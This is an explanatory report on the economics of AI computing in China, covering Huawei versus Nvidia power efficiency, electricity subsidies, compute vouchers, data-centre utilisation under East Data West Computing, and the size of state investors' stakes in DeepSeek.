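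Hardware that matches one GB200 costs about $1.83 per hour from Huawei and $0.95 from Nvidia when its price is spread over its life at Epoch AI's rate. The difference of about 90 cents is more than ten times the 6 cents saved by paying average Chinese electricity prices instead of EU ones, and it doesn't include the extra power that Huawei's system uses.

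## Can cheap electricity make up for less efficient chips?

Cheap electricity only partly makes up for less efficient chips. At average industrial prices, a Chinese data centre spends less on power than an EU one only if its chips use less than about 1.5 times as much electricity for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.5 times as much as the Nvidia system it competes with. Local subsidies can offset most or all of the resulting difference in power bills. But Huawei's hardware also costs more for the same computing, and even free electricity would not cover that difference.

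### Performance per watt

Engineers measure efficiency as performance per watt, which is a chip's operations per second divided by the power it draws. A chip with half the performance per watt of another uses twice as much electricity for the same work.

Each operation switches transistors on and off, and the power this takes is roughly:

power = share of transistors switching × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

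Capacitance is the amount of charge that the transistors and their wires take up at a given voltage. Newer manufacturing processes lower capacitance by making transistors smaller and wires shorter, and they usually allow a slightly lower voltage too. Power is proportional to the square of voltage, so lowering voltage by 10% cuts power by 19%. A chip from an older process therefore uses more energy per operation, even if its design is just as good.

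Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead until 2030. Smaller transistors generally improve both density and efficiency, though the two are not the same. Huawei does not dispute the gap. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) said that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

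### Huawei's system and Nvidia's

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The table combines ratios from that comparison with the two companies' chip specifications and ChinaTalk's figure of 600 kilowatts for the Huawei system.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei as a multiple of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
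| Peak 16-bit computing, petaflops | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory, terabytes | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,230 | 580 | 2.1 |
| Power, kilowatts | 600 | 146 | 4.1 |
| 16-bit teraflops per watt | 0.50 | 1.23 | 0.4 |

For the same amount of 16-bit computing, Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's. For the same memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is generating an answer, it needs 1.9 times as much. The 16-bit comparison understates the gap. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* points out that Nvidia's system is faster still with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which many developers now use for inference.

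By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems of this type, and its newer Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The largest of the newer systems, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin-based NVL144, but it fills 160 cabinets while Nvidia's system fills one. He did not say how much electricity it would use.

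A smaller product gives some idea of how efficient Huawei's newer chips are. Lockwood, who keeps a technical reference on AI chips, lists an Ascend 950 card that performs 425 trillion 16-bit operations per second (425 teraflops) and draws less than 600 watts, which is at least 0.7 teraflops per watt. A GB200 chip on its own achieves about 1.9, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of power use inside Nvidia's servers. The newer Huawei chips may therefore still need up to 2.7 times as much electricity for the same 16-bit work.

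### What it costs to link so many chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, closely enough that they can work on one model together. Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its cabinet with copper cables. Copper carries such fast signals only a short way, so Huawei's CloudMatrix, which fills 16 cabinets, needs optical modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 of these modules in one CloudMatrix. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with similar optics in 2022, but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

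The optics use a lot of power. TechNode reports that Huawei says its planned Ascend 960 system will save over 550 kilowatts by replacing 40,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 more efficient units. That is about 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 chips, more than a fifth of what the Ascend 950 card draws.

More parts also mean more faults. For the same peak computing, CloudMatrix needs 3.2 times as many chips as Nvidia's system, so if its chips fail as often as Nvidia's, it will have 3.2 times as many chip failures. Faults are already common in large Nvidia clusters. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Xu said that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by detecting a broken path within about 100 nanoseconds and switching to another.

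Programming is harder too. In Nvidia's cabinet, all the chips can exchange data with each other at full speed at once. CloudMatrix can also do this, but at less than half the speed per chip. The 8,192-chip system can't, because distant chips share connections that may become congested. Programmers therefore have to divide up a model so that the chips that communicate most are close together. This is easier with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each token.

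Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming software, CANN, years behind Nvidia's CUDA, so Huawei's chips probably waste more of their theoretical speed. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that software improvements alone raised tokens per megawatt by a factor of about 1.7 in six weeks for DeepSeek's V4 model on Nvidia's B200 chips. That gain is larger than the difference between average Chinese and EU electricity prices.

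### Discounts for data centres with Chinese chips

In late 2025, several Chinese technology companies complained to officials that domestic chips were raising their costs, after Beijing barred them from buying Nvidia's. The provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by up to 50%. Data centres that use foreign chips do not qualify. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, which summarises a Financial Times report, puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. Some local governments also offered enough in cash incentives to run a data centre for about a year.

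Experts cited in the same report said that Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity per token than Nvidia's H20. The full discount more than offsets this, since a chip that uses 1.5 times as much electricity at half the price has a 25% lower power bill. Local governments may therefore have wanted to fill their data centres as well as compensate for inefficient chips. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* treats the discounts as evidence of weak demand, and reports that some western data centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity.

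The H20 is a poor yardstick for Europe and Japan, where developers can buy much better chips, and it may no longer be a good one for China. Huawei claims that its Ascend 950PR has 2.87 times the H20's inference performance (Uko, 2026, *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*). Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts, so if Huawei is right, a 600-watt card with the new chip would do nearly twice as much work per watt as the H20.

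### The break-even point

The power bill for a given job is the electricity used multiplied by its price. A Chinese data centre therefore loses its advantage when its chips need more electricity than its rival's by the same factor as the rival's price exceeds its own:

break-even ratio = rival's electricity price ÷ Chinese electricity price

At 11.5 cents in the EU and 7.7 cents in China, the limit is 1.5. Halving the average Chinese price raises it to 3.0, but the reported price after the discount is 5.6 cents, which gives a limit of 2.1. The Tokyo and Kyushu columns use the June 2026 tariffs with the full renewable surcharge, and the French column uses the 2025 price for medium-sized industrial users.

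| Price in China, cents per kWh | EU average (11.5) | France (8) | Kyushu (12.1) | Tokyo (16.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial average (7.7) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reported price after discount (5.6) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Half the industrial average (3.85) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

At average prices, CloudMatrix's ratio of 2.5 is above all these limits, so a company using it in China would pay more for power than one using Nvidia's GB200 in the EU or Japan. At 5.6 cents, the company in China would pay less than one in Tokyo but about 20% more than one paying the EU average. At the same price, it would pay slightly less than the EU company for work that depends mainly on memory bandwidth, where the ratio is 1.9.

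Rubin will make this harder. Nvidia claims it delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. If that held for every workload, CloudMatrix would need more than 13 times as much electricity as a Rubin system to do the same work. The claim may well be optimistic, but even just over 1.2 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt would push CloudMatrix past the 3.0 limit.

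Hardware costs matter more than electricity prices. A GB200 at Epoch AI's model site uses about 1.6 kWh an hour, including cooling, which costs 19 cents at the EU average price. Electricity for Huawei hardware that does the same work would cost 31 cents an hour at the average Chinese price, 23 cents at the reported discounted price and 16 cents at half the average. The Huawei hardware also costs about 90 cents an hour more to buy, so even free electricity would offset only about a fifth of that difference.

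Most Chinese developers can't choose a GB200, and for them the quantity of power matters more than its price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If each draws as much power as a chip in CloudMatrix, they will need about 2.3 GW before cooling, less than 1% of the generating capacity that China plans to add in an average year. China can therefore run all the chips it makes despite their inefficiency, but building more power stations won't increase the supply of chips. The same hardware would be a much greater handicap around Frankfurt or Tokyo, where grid connections are scarce, because a site with a given power supply would get only 40% as much 16-bit computing from CloudMatrix as from Nvidia's system.

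### Serving a model on 100,000 Chinese chips

Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* contains the most detailed account of large-scale inference on Chinese chips. The company says it runs models on more than 100,000 domestic chips and that its inference cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, was the first model it served to very heavy public traffic entirely on a cluster of these chips.

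Memory was the main obstacle. Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of computing but relatively little memory traffic. In the second, called decode, the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read both the model's weights and the KV cache, which holds data computed from the text so far. The cache grows with the length of the text, and Z.ai wanted its model to handle a million tokens.

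The company describes several workarounds:

- It gave prefill, decode and the processing of images and other media to separate groups of chips, so that it could expand each group independently.
- It traded computing for bandwidth. One common way to do this is to recalculate intermediate results instead of fetching them from memory.
- It traded communication for memory, which generally means dividing data among many chips and sending it over the network when needed.
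- It designed the model to need less memory traffic. Only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters are active for each token, and a cheaper method of looking back over earlier text limits the cost of long prompts.

Z.ai says the cluster's performance tripled on the same hardware. If power use stayed the same, each token needed two thirds less electricity, a far bigger saving than any discount could provide. A tripling would also cut the total cost per token by two thirds, so some of the 80% fall must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the cheaper model design.

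Z.ai says that cost per token for coding on domestic chips is now comparable to that on "mainstream imported GPUs", but it does not name those GPUs. If it means the H20 and other chips that Chinese companies could import legally, the claim is plausible but shows little about how Z.ai's costs compare with those of a European company using Blackwell.

*MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports the company's bolder claim that M4 produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, as many as rival models on Nvidia's GB300. Because the models differ, this comparison does not test the chips alone. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chip, so M4 probably needs much less memory traffic per token than its rivals. M4 might therefore run faster on a GB300, and a developer in France or Japan could use similar methods on Nvidia hardware.

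### Training is harder

A fault in one group of chips affects only some customers during inference, but it can stop the whole run during training. CloudMatrix also trails Nvidia's system by more in computing speed per watt, which matters most for training, than in memory bandwidth per watt.

DeepSeek's experience shows how different training and inference are. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But Shan and colleagues found that when DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, Huawei chips handled part of its API traffic from the first day.

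Huawei says developers can train leading models on its 384-chip system alone, but 陶's account of the claim names no leading model trained that way. In its announcement, Z.ai describes domestic chips as "a primary inference compute resource" but does not say which chips trained GLM-5.3. These omissions, along with reported signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, suggest that Chinese developers still depend on American hardware for their best models. Huawei's 950DT, designed for both training and decode, may change that, but it was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

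## What has China's public support for data centres achieved?

Public support has helped China build a lot of computing capacity in places with cheap power, but much of it stood idle at first. Some data centres in western China used only 20% to 30% of their computing capacity, against an official target of more than 60%. Developers benefited from the glut because it made computing cheaper to rent. Demand has since caught up, and in 2026 the leading developers are short of good chips. City vouchers can take 30% or more off a start-up's computing bill, but they are too small to matter much to a large developer.

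### How "East Data, West Computing" works

Most of China's demand for computing comes from eastern cities, where land and power are expensive. "East Data, West Computing", a programme the central government launched in 2022, sends work that can wait to data centres in the west and keeps work that needs an instant response near its users. In People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), an official who works on the network's technical standards gives model training and film rendering as examples of work that can wait, and remote surgery as an example of work that can't.

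The programme has eight hub regions. Four are close to many users: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau area, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, have cheap power but few local customers. According to The Strategist, a national plan for 2021–2023 set targets of 20% more server racks each year, more than 200 exaflops of computing power (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), and more than 60% of capacity in use.

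The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, decides with other ministries where the hubs go. Provincial and city governments compete for projects by offering land and subsidies. State telecom companies, above all China Mobile and China Telecom, lay the cables and run many of the data centres. Private companies also build data centres. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies have set up in Inner Mongolia and together invested more than 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion).

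### Land, tax relief and loans

Cheap land lowers the cost of a data centre's building but not of its chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year. The building accounts for about $1.3 billion of this, including a small amount for land. Tax relief on profits doesn't directly help an AI developer that makes a loss, although a profitable data centre owner could pass some of the saving on to it.

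Cheap loans can save much more. In the same model, each percentage point off the cost of capital saves about $250 million a year. A loan that covered half the investment at two points below the market rate would save that much. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo reports that some large Chinese banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. That makes loans easier to get, but not necessarily cheaper.

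A developer that rents computing power benefits from these measures only if the data centre's owner lowers the rent. The same is true of the power discounts for sites with Chinese chips. Compute vouchers help the developer more directly, because the city pays part of the rent.

### What a voucher saves a start-up

At least 17 cities promised AI computing vouchers in the first wave, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each, according to China Economic Review's *China offers AI ‘vouchers’ to start-ups*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Shenzhen later set aside 500 million yuan a year to cover up to 50% of the cost of renting computing power, or up to 60% for start-ups, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* puts the highest subsidy rate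 anywhere in China at 80%.

Shanghai covers up to 30% from a budget of 600 million yuan (about $84 million), according to Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Suppose a start-up there rents one server with eight Nvidia H100s at the March 2025 price of 75,000 yuan a month:

- Rent for a year: 75,000 × 12 = 900,000 yuan.
- Voucher at the full 30%: 270,000 yuan, or about $38,000.
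- Cost to the start-up: 630,000 yuan, or about $1.25 per chip-hour instead of $1.80.

The saving of about 54 cents per chip-hour is nine times the saving from running a GB200 at average Chinese electricity prices instead of EU ones. But part of it may go to data centre owners, who can charge more when chips are scarce and customers have vouchers.

The size of the budget limits what the vouchers can achieve. A $280,000 voucher covering 30% of the rent would subsidise about seven of these servers, or 60 chips, for a year. That is enough to adapt an existing model but far too few chips to train a leading one. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3. If a company in Shanghai rented that many for a year, it would need 69 million yuan in vouchers, more than a tenth of the city's voucher budget. Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was about 130 times that budget.

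Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers, according to Lian (2026). The Strategist argues that more generous vouchers in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu made the east more attractive for data centres. If so, local subsidies worked against the national policy of moving computing west.

### How much of the capacity was in use

By 2024, 633 large and very large data centres were operating under the programme, and China's total computing power had reached 268 exaflops, well above the target. Use of this capacity lagged behind. The table lists the main estimates in order of publication. The first comes from a government research centre cited in The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024), the second from Chinese media reports that MIT Technology Review collected and TechRadar summarised, and the third from The Strategist. The last two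 come from company heads quoted in the China Securities Journal's *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026).

| What the figure measures | Share in use | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors in privately held servers | Under 5% | October 2024 |
| New data centre capacity from the 2023–24 boom | As little as 20% | 2025 |
| Some western data centres | 20–30% | After November 2025 |
| AI computing centres, national average | Below 60% | June 2026 |
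| AI chips rented by ordinary business customers | Rarely above 20% | June 2026 |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show a steady improvement from 5% to 60%. A customer may rent a chip for a month but use it for only a few days, so the data centre's owner is paid for a chip that is mostly idle.

Both figures from 2026 are unofficial and come from executives with a commercial reason to stress waste. Xia Lixue, who gave the national average, runs Infinigence, which makes different kinds of chips work together. Fang Lei, who gave the figure for business customers, heads DataCanvas, which charges for computing by the amount used. Still, if Xia is right, the average centre in mid-2026 was below the level the government had wanted years earlier.

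### Why western sites stood empty

Distance was one cause. The Strategist argues that western sites could not serve eastern users quickly enough, so eastern data stayed in the east. This explanation is weaker now. The China Securities Journal reports that by March 2026 the delay between any province and the eight hubs was below 20 milliseconds. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so its user would not notice such a delay. Even an AI agent that made 100 requests one after another would lose less than two seconds.

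Data links were also expensive. Fang says that a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing now costs 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, down from more than 1 million two years ago. Electricity costs about 1 yuan per kWh in Shanghai and 0.35 in Inner Mongolia, so a company that moved equipment drawing just 45 kilowatts would save about 250,000 yuan a year, roughly the price of that line. A line to the far west would cost more, since Jinan and Beijing are fairly close together, but moving about three of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets would save enough to cover even ten times the price. Transmission charges are therefore a serious obstacle for small users and a minor one for large developers.

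Many owners had planned their sites for training AI models, and TechSpot reports that such sites were often poorly equipped when demand shifted to inference. Xia says that Chinese centres use more than ten kinds of chip with incompatible software, so a customer can't easily move a program from one site to another. Operators of remote sites also struggled to hire skilled staff.

According to eMarketer, MIT Technology Review found that some data centre operators had never intended to do AI work and wanted the subsidised electricity or state-backed loans.

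Local governments encouraged data centre construction because it raised their growth figures and, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection, helped them meet digitalisation targets. Shaanxi was not a hub but built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one.

President Xi Jinping eventually complained in public, telling a Communist Party meeting that officials kept proposing the same few kinds of project, such as AI, computing and electric vehicles. He asked whether every province needed those industries, and warned officials against investing recklessly and leaving their posts before the debts came due.

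### Guizhou

Guizhou, a province in the south-west, was the programme's showcase. It has a cool climate and cheap power, and its government subsidised data centres heavily. The Strategist reports that the province has not made a profit on them, has high debts, and has had corruption cases in its data industry. It also notes that Guizhou ranks only 22nd among China's regional economies, but this is weak evidence because Guizhou was one of China's poorest provinces long before it built data centres.

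Companies still want to build there. *China shifting massive AI data center complexes to rural provinces* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported that Huawei and Tencent were expanding in the province, and quoted residents who welcomed the new roads and jobs. It cautioned that people in China can't freely object to central policy. Huawei and Tencent can fill a remote site with their own work, while a local owner has to find tenants.

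A data centre can thus be a poor investment for the province but a good deal for the company that uses it. The same applies to the national glut. By March 2025, H100 rents had fallen 58% from their peak, almost twice the largest discount a Shanghai voucher provides. Subsidies were only one reason for the fall, as private investors had also overbuilt and the chips were ageing. But while it lasted, overbuilding was probably worth more to developers than the vouchers.

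### The shortage of 2026

Demand then rose quickly. In March 2026, Chinese users consumed more than 140 trillion tokens a day, over 1,000 times as many as in early 2024, according to the National Data Administration. In April, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices because they lacked chips. Zhipu had cut sales of its coding subscription by 80%. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it could not buy enough GPUs.

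Idle capacity did little to relieve this shortage. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the China Securities Journal that combining different kinds of chip in one system is especially hard, and that distance between data and chips wastes resources. A developer that needs thousands of fast, closely connected chips gains little from a few hundred older ones in each of several provinces.

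China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, Xinhua reports. Official statistics count AI computing differently from the 268 exaflops figure above. Nearly two thirds of the capacity is less than a year old, so the worst reports of idle data centres date from when China had much less of it. If the total counts 16-bit operations, it matches the computing power of about 870,000 Nvidia GB200s, or fewer than two of the 1 GW sites in Epoch AI's model.

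Computing work seems to be moving to the places planners chose. Computing centres in the eight hubs used about 39.5% more electricity each year over three years, People's Daily reported in May. The rate was 66.5% in Inner Mongolia and 33.3% around Beijing. Electricity use is better evidence of this than capacity, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. Qingyang, a hub in Gansu, had no large server halls in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 exaflops, about 7% of China's AI capacity, and it expects to pass 200 by the end of 2026.

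The central government has tightened its rules as well. It says every data centre should use at least 60% of its capacity, and nobody should build a new large one in a city where existing centres use less than half of theirs. Rising demand has probably done more than these rules to fill data centres, and local governments still compete. Chongqing's city government plans to have 100 exaflops of shareable AI computing by 2027, partly through sites in Xinjiang. Sinolytics, a consultancy, counted six districts that launched subsidies of up to 20 million yuan per recipient within one week for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent.

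### The $295 billion network

Parts of the planned national network for sharing idle capacity already exist. A test platform in Shenzhen monitors about 72% of China's AI capacity, and a national marketplace has more than 10,000 business users. But Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it is still unresolved whether one body should assign the work and how participants should share the revenue.

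On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. According to its unnamed sources, state telecom companies would run most of the sites and link them by 2028, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. The talks were at an early stage.

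Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) also reported the plan. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that in January 2025 officials had already projected total investment of 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion). Trivium China calls the sum "peanuts" because it comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies will invest $760 billion in 2026.

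Still, $60 billion a year is a lot compared with the supply of Chinese chips. At ChinaTalk's prices, a gigawatt of Huawei systems costs about $19 billion, including the building, so the money would pay for roughly 3 GW a year. All the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 2.3 GW, and private companies want them too. The money will be hard to spend unless Chinese factories produce many more chips or Beijing lets in more foreign ones.

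Official statements also suggest a smaller role for public money than Bloomberg's sources described. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) quotes the NDRC as saying market forces will play the decisive role. In July the NDRC forecast 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This total may be consistent with Bloomberg's figure, because Bloomberg's leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

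The "six networks" programme covers computing, water, power, telecoms, urban pipes and logistics. In August, the NDRC was still working out how to finance the programme, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). The table's figures for central funds come from the Henan government's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026), and those for Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, come from Zhang and Xu (2026).

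| Item | Yuan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Six networks, five years | 25 trillion | Projection, with financing undecided in August 2026 |
| Computing networks, 2026–2030 | 4 trillion | Forecast, mainly company money |
| State-led data centre network, five years | 2 trillion | Draft |
| Central budget and special bonds for infrastructure, 2026 | 1.755 trillion | Funded, but for projects of every kind |
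| Jiujiang's industry fund | 2 billion | 1.085 billion paid out, including for power projects |
| Shanghai's compute vouchers | 600 million | Announced budget |
| Hohhot's support for computing and AI | 128 million a year | Annual budget, including the vouchers above |

The largest sums are thus the least certain, and the money that cities have set aside specifically for computing is thousands of times smaller.

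### The Five-Year Plan and AI Plus

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) provides for the national network and gives the central government more control over where data centres go. Schaefer attributes this to the American chip restrictions. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but it can get more work out of the chips China already has.

The plan also extends AI Plus, a programme to spread the use of AI in industry, science, culture and public services. AI Plus helps developers mainly by finding them customers, while vouchers and cheap power lower their costs. Government bodies are to buy more computing services, and smaller companies are to get cheaper access. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks the plan sets out many aspirations but few specifics.

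In 2025, for example, Shanghai budgeted 300 million yuan to subsidise organisations that use another company's language model. The subsidy pays up to half the cost, with a maximum of 5 million yuan. If every contract received the full half, the budget would support 600 million yuan of sales. Model developers would not receive all of that, because the subsidy also covers models that customers run on their own systems, and much of the money spent on an open-weight model could go to the firm that installs it.

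The plan's support for public cloud services may do more to increase the supply of computing. Schaefer cites an official think tank's estimate that China's cloud use rate is about 28%, compared with 60% in the United States. Many state companies and agencies keep their own small data centres, which compete with cloud companies for the same chips and use them less efficiently. If these state companies and agencies moved their work to shared clouds, developers could get more computing from the existing supply of chips.

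## Does the Chinese state take part in developing the models?

No public evidence shows Chinese state bodies designing or training the current models of DeepSeek, MiniMax or Alibaba. Z.ai has closer ties to the state, since it grew out of a public university and a government-backed laboratory, and city funds supplied much of its capital in 2025. State investors now own just under 5% of DeepSeek, but nearly all of that stake is non-voting, and DeepSeek released its best-known models before it had any outside shareholders. The government has much more influence as a regulator. It decides which chatbots can be offered to the Chinese public and what they may say, and it has pressed developers to use Chinese chips.

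### What would show state involvement

Each kind of involvement leaves different traces. The table sets out what to look for and what there is in DeepSeek's case.

| Kind of involvement | What would show it | Evidence for DeepSeek | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Grants in company accounts, payments by state funds | About 29.5 billion yuan in 2026, none known before | Amounts from unnamed sources, names of most investors from company registers |
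| Ownership or votes | Registers, shareholder agreements | Just under 5% of the shares, nearly all without votes | Stakes calculated from registers and press reports, voting terms from unnamed sources |
| Regulation and direction | Published rules, official orders | Content rules, pressure over chips, travel limits | Content rules published, the rest mostly from unnamed sources |
| Technical work | Author lists, shared computers, seconded staff | Joint papers with public universities | Published papers |

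### Who paid for DeepSeek

DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its work out of trading profits, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026). High-Flyer had already spent about 1 billion yuan on a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before it set up DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any known state stake. Small local grants or tax breaks could have gone unnoticed, since DeepSeek doesn't have to publish accounts, but nothing suggests that they paid for a significant part of the work.

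DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. There had been speculation that the state's main chip fund would lead the round instead. Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, supplied about 1 billion, or 2% of the round.

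That AI fund reportedly got better terms than any other outside investor. It bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with voting rights and no lock-up, while the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and keep their holdings for five years. The news site The Information reported these terms, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, whose summary The Standard carried, could not immediately verify them.

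The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), and this time state investors supplied about 27% of it, according to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site that summarised The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks. The AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan.

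Company registers confirm part of this account. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (每日经济新闻, 2026) lists 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, a holding partnership, including Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom. The partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each account for about 7.7% of the contributions, according to *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global).

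### How large the state's stakes are

China Mobile's share of DeepSeek is its share of the partnership multiplied by the partnership's share of the company:

7.7% × 17.265% = 1.3%

A Chinese luggage maker told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). At that valuation, the AI fund's first investment of 1 billion yuan bought about 0.3% of DeepSeek. The shares issued in the second round have since diluted this stake to 0.23%.

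| State investor | Paid, billion yuan | Share of DeepSeek now | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund, first round | 1 | 0.23% | Yes, reportedly |
| National AI fund, second round | 1 | 0.16% | Unclear |
| China Mobile | About 8 | 1.3% | No |
| Citic Securities entity | About 8 | 1.3% | No |
| All state investors, both rounds | 29.5 | 4.9% | Only the AI fund |

The figure in the last row depends on what counts as a state investor. It could be somewhat higher, because the state-owned chipmaker SMIC also took part and some of the private funds may manage money for public bodies.

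郑 reports that second-round investors have no votes, but judging by the registry figures, the AI fund may again be an exception. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by about 21.1%, slightly more than the new partnership's shares account for. The remainder is about 0.16% of the company, which is what 1 billion yuan would buy at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion. If the fund bought shares directly a second time, it has about 0.4% of DeepSeek in voting shares. This is a guess because the published figures are rounded.

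Liang decides how the partnership votes. Its managing partner is a firm he owns 99% of, and that firm needs only a 0.0001% stake in the partnership to run it. China Mobile and the others share in any profit but have no say in how the partnership uses its shares.

The state's money is now large enough to matter for research. Zhidongxi reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China by the end of the second round. At that price, the 28.5 billion yuan from state investors would buy about 12,000 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 older ones. But DeepSeek could probably have raised the money elsewhere, since private investors supplied about 77 billion yuan, well above the original target of 50 billion.

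Liang's behaviour also suggests he was in a strong position. In July he suspended the second funding round, partly because he was annoyed that comments attributed to him had leaked, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The investors came back three months later and accepted a higher valuation, still without votes.

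### Why a small stake can still carry influence

With less than half a per cent of the shares, the AI fund has almost no power through its votes alone. Chinese company law requires a simple majority for most shareholder decisions and two thirds for major ones, so the fund can't block either kind by itself.

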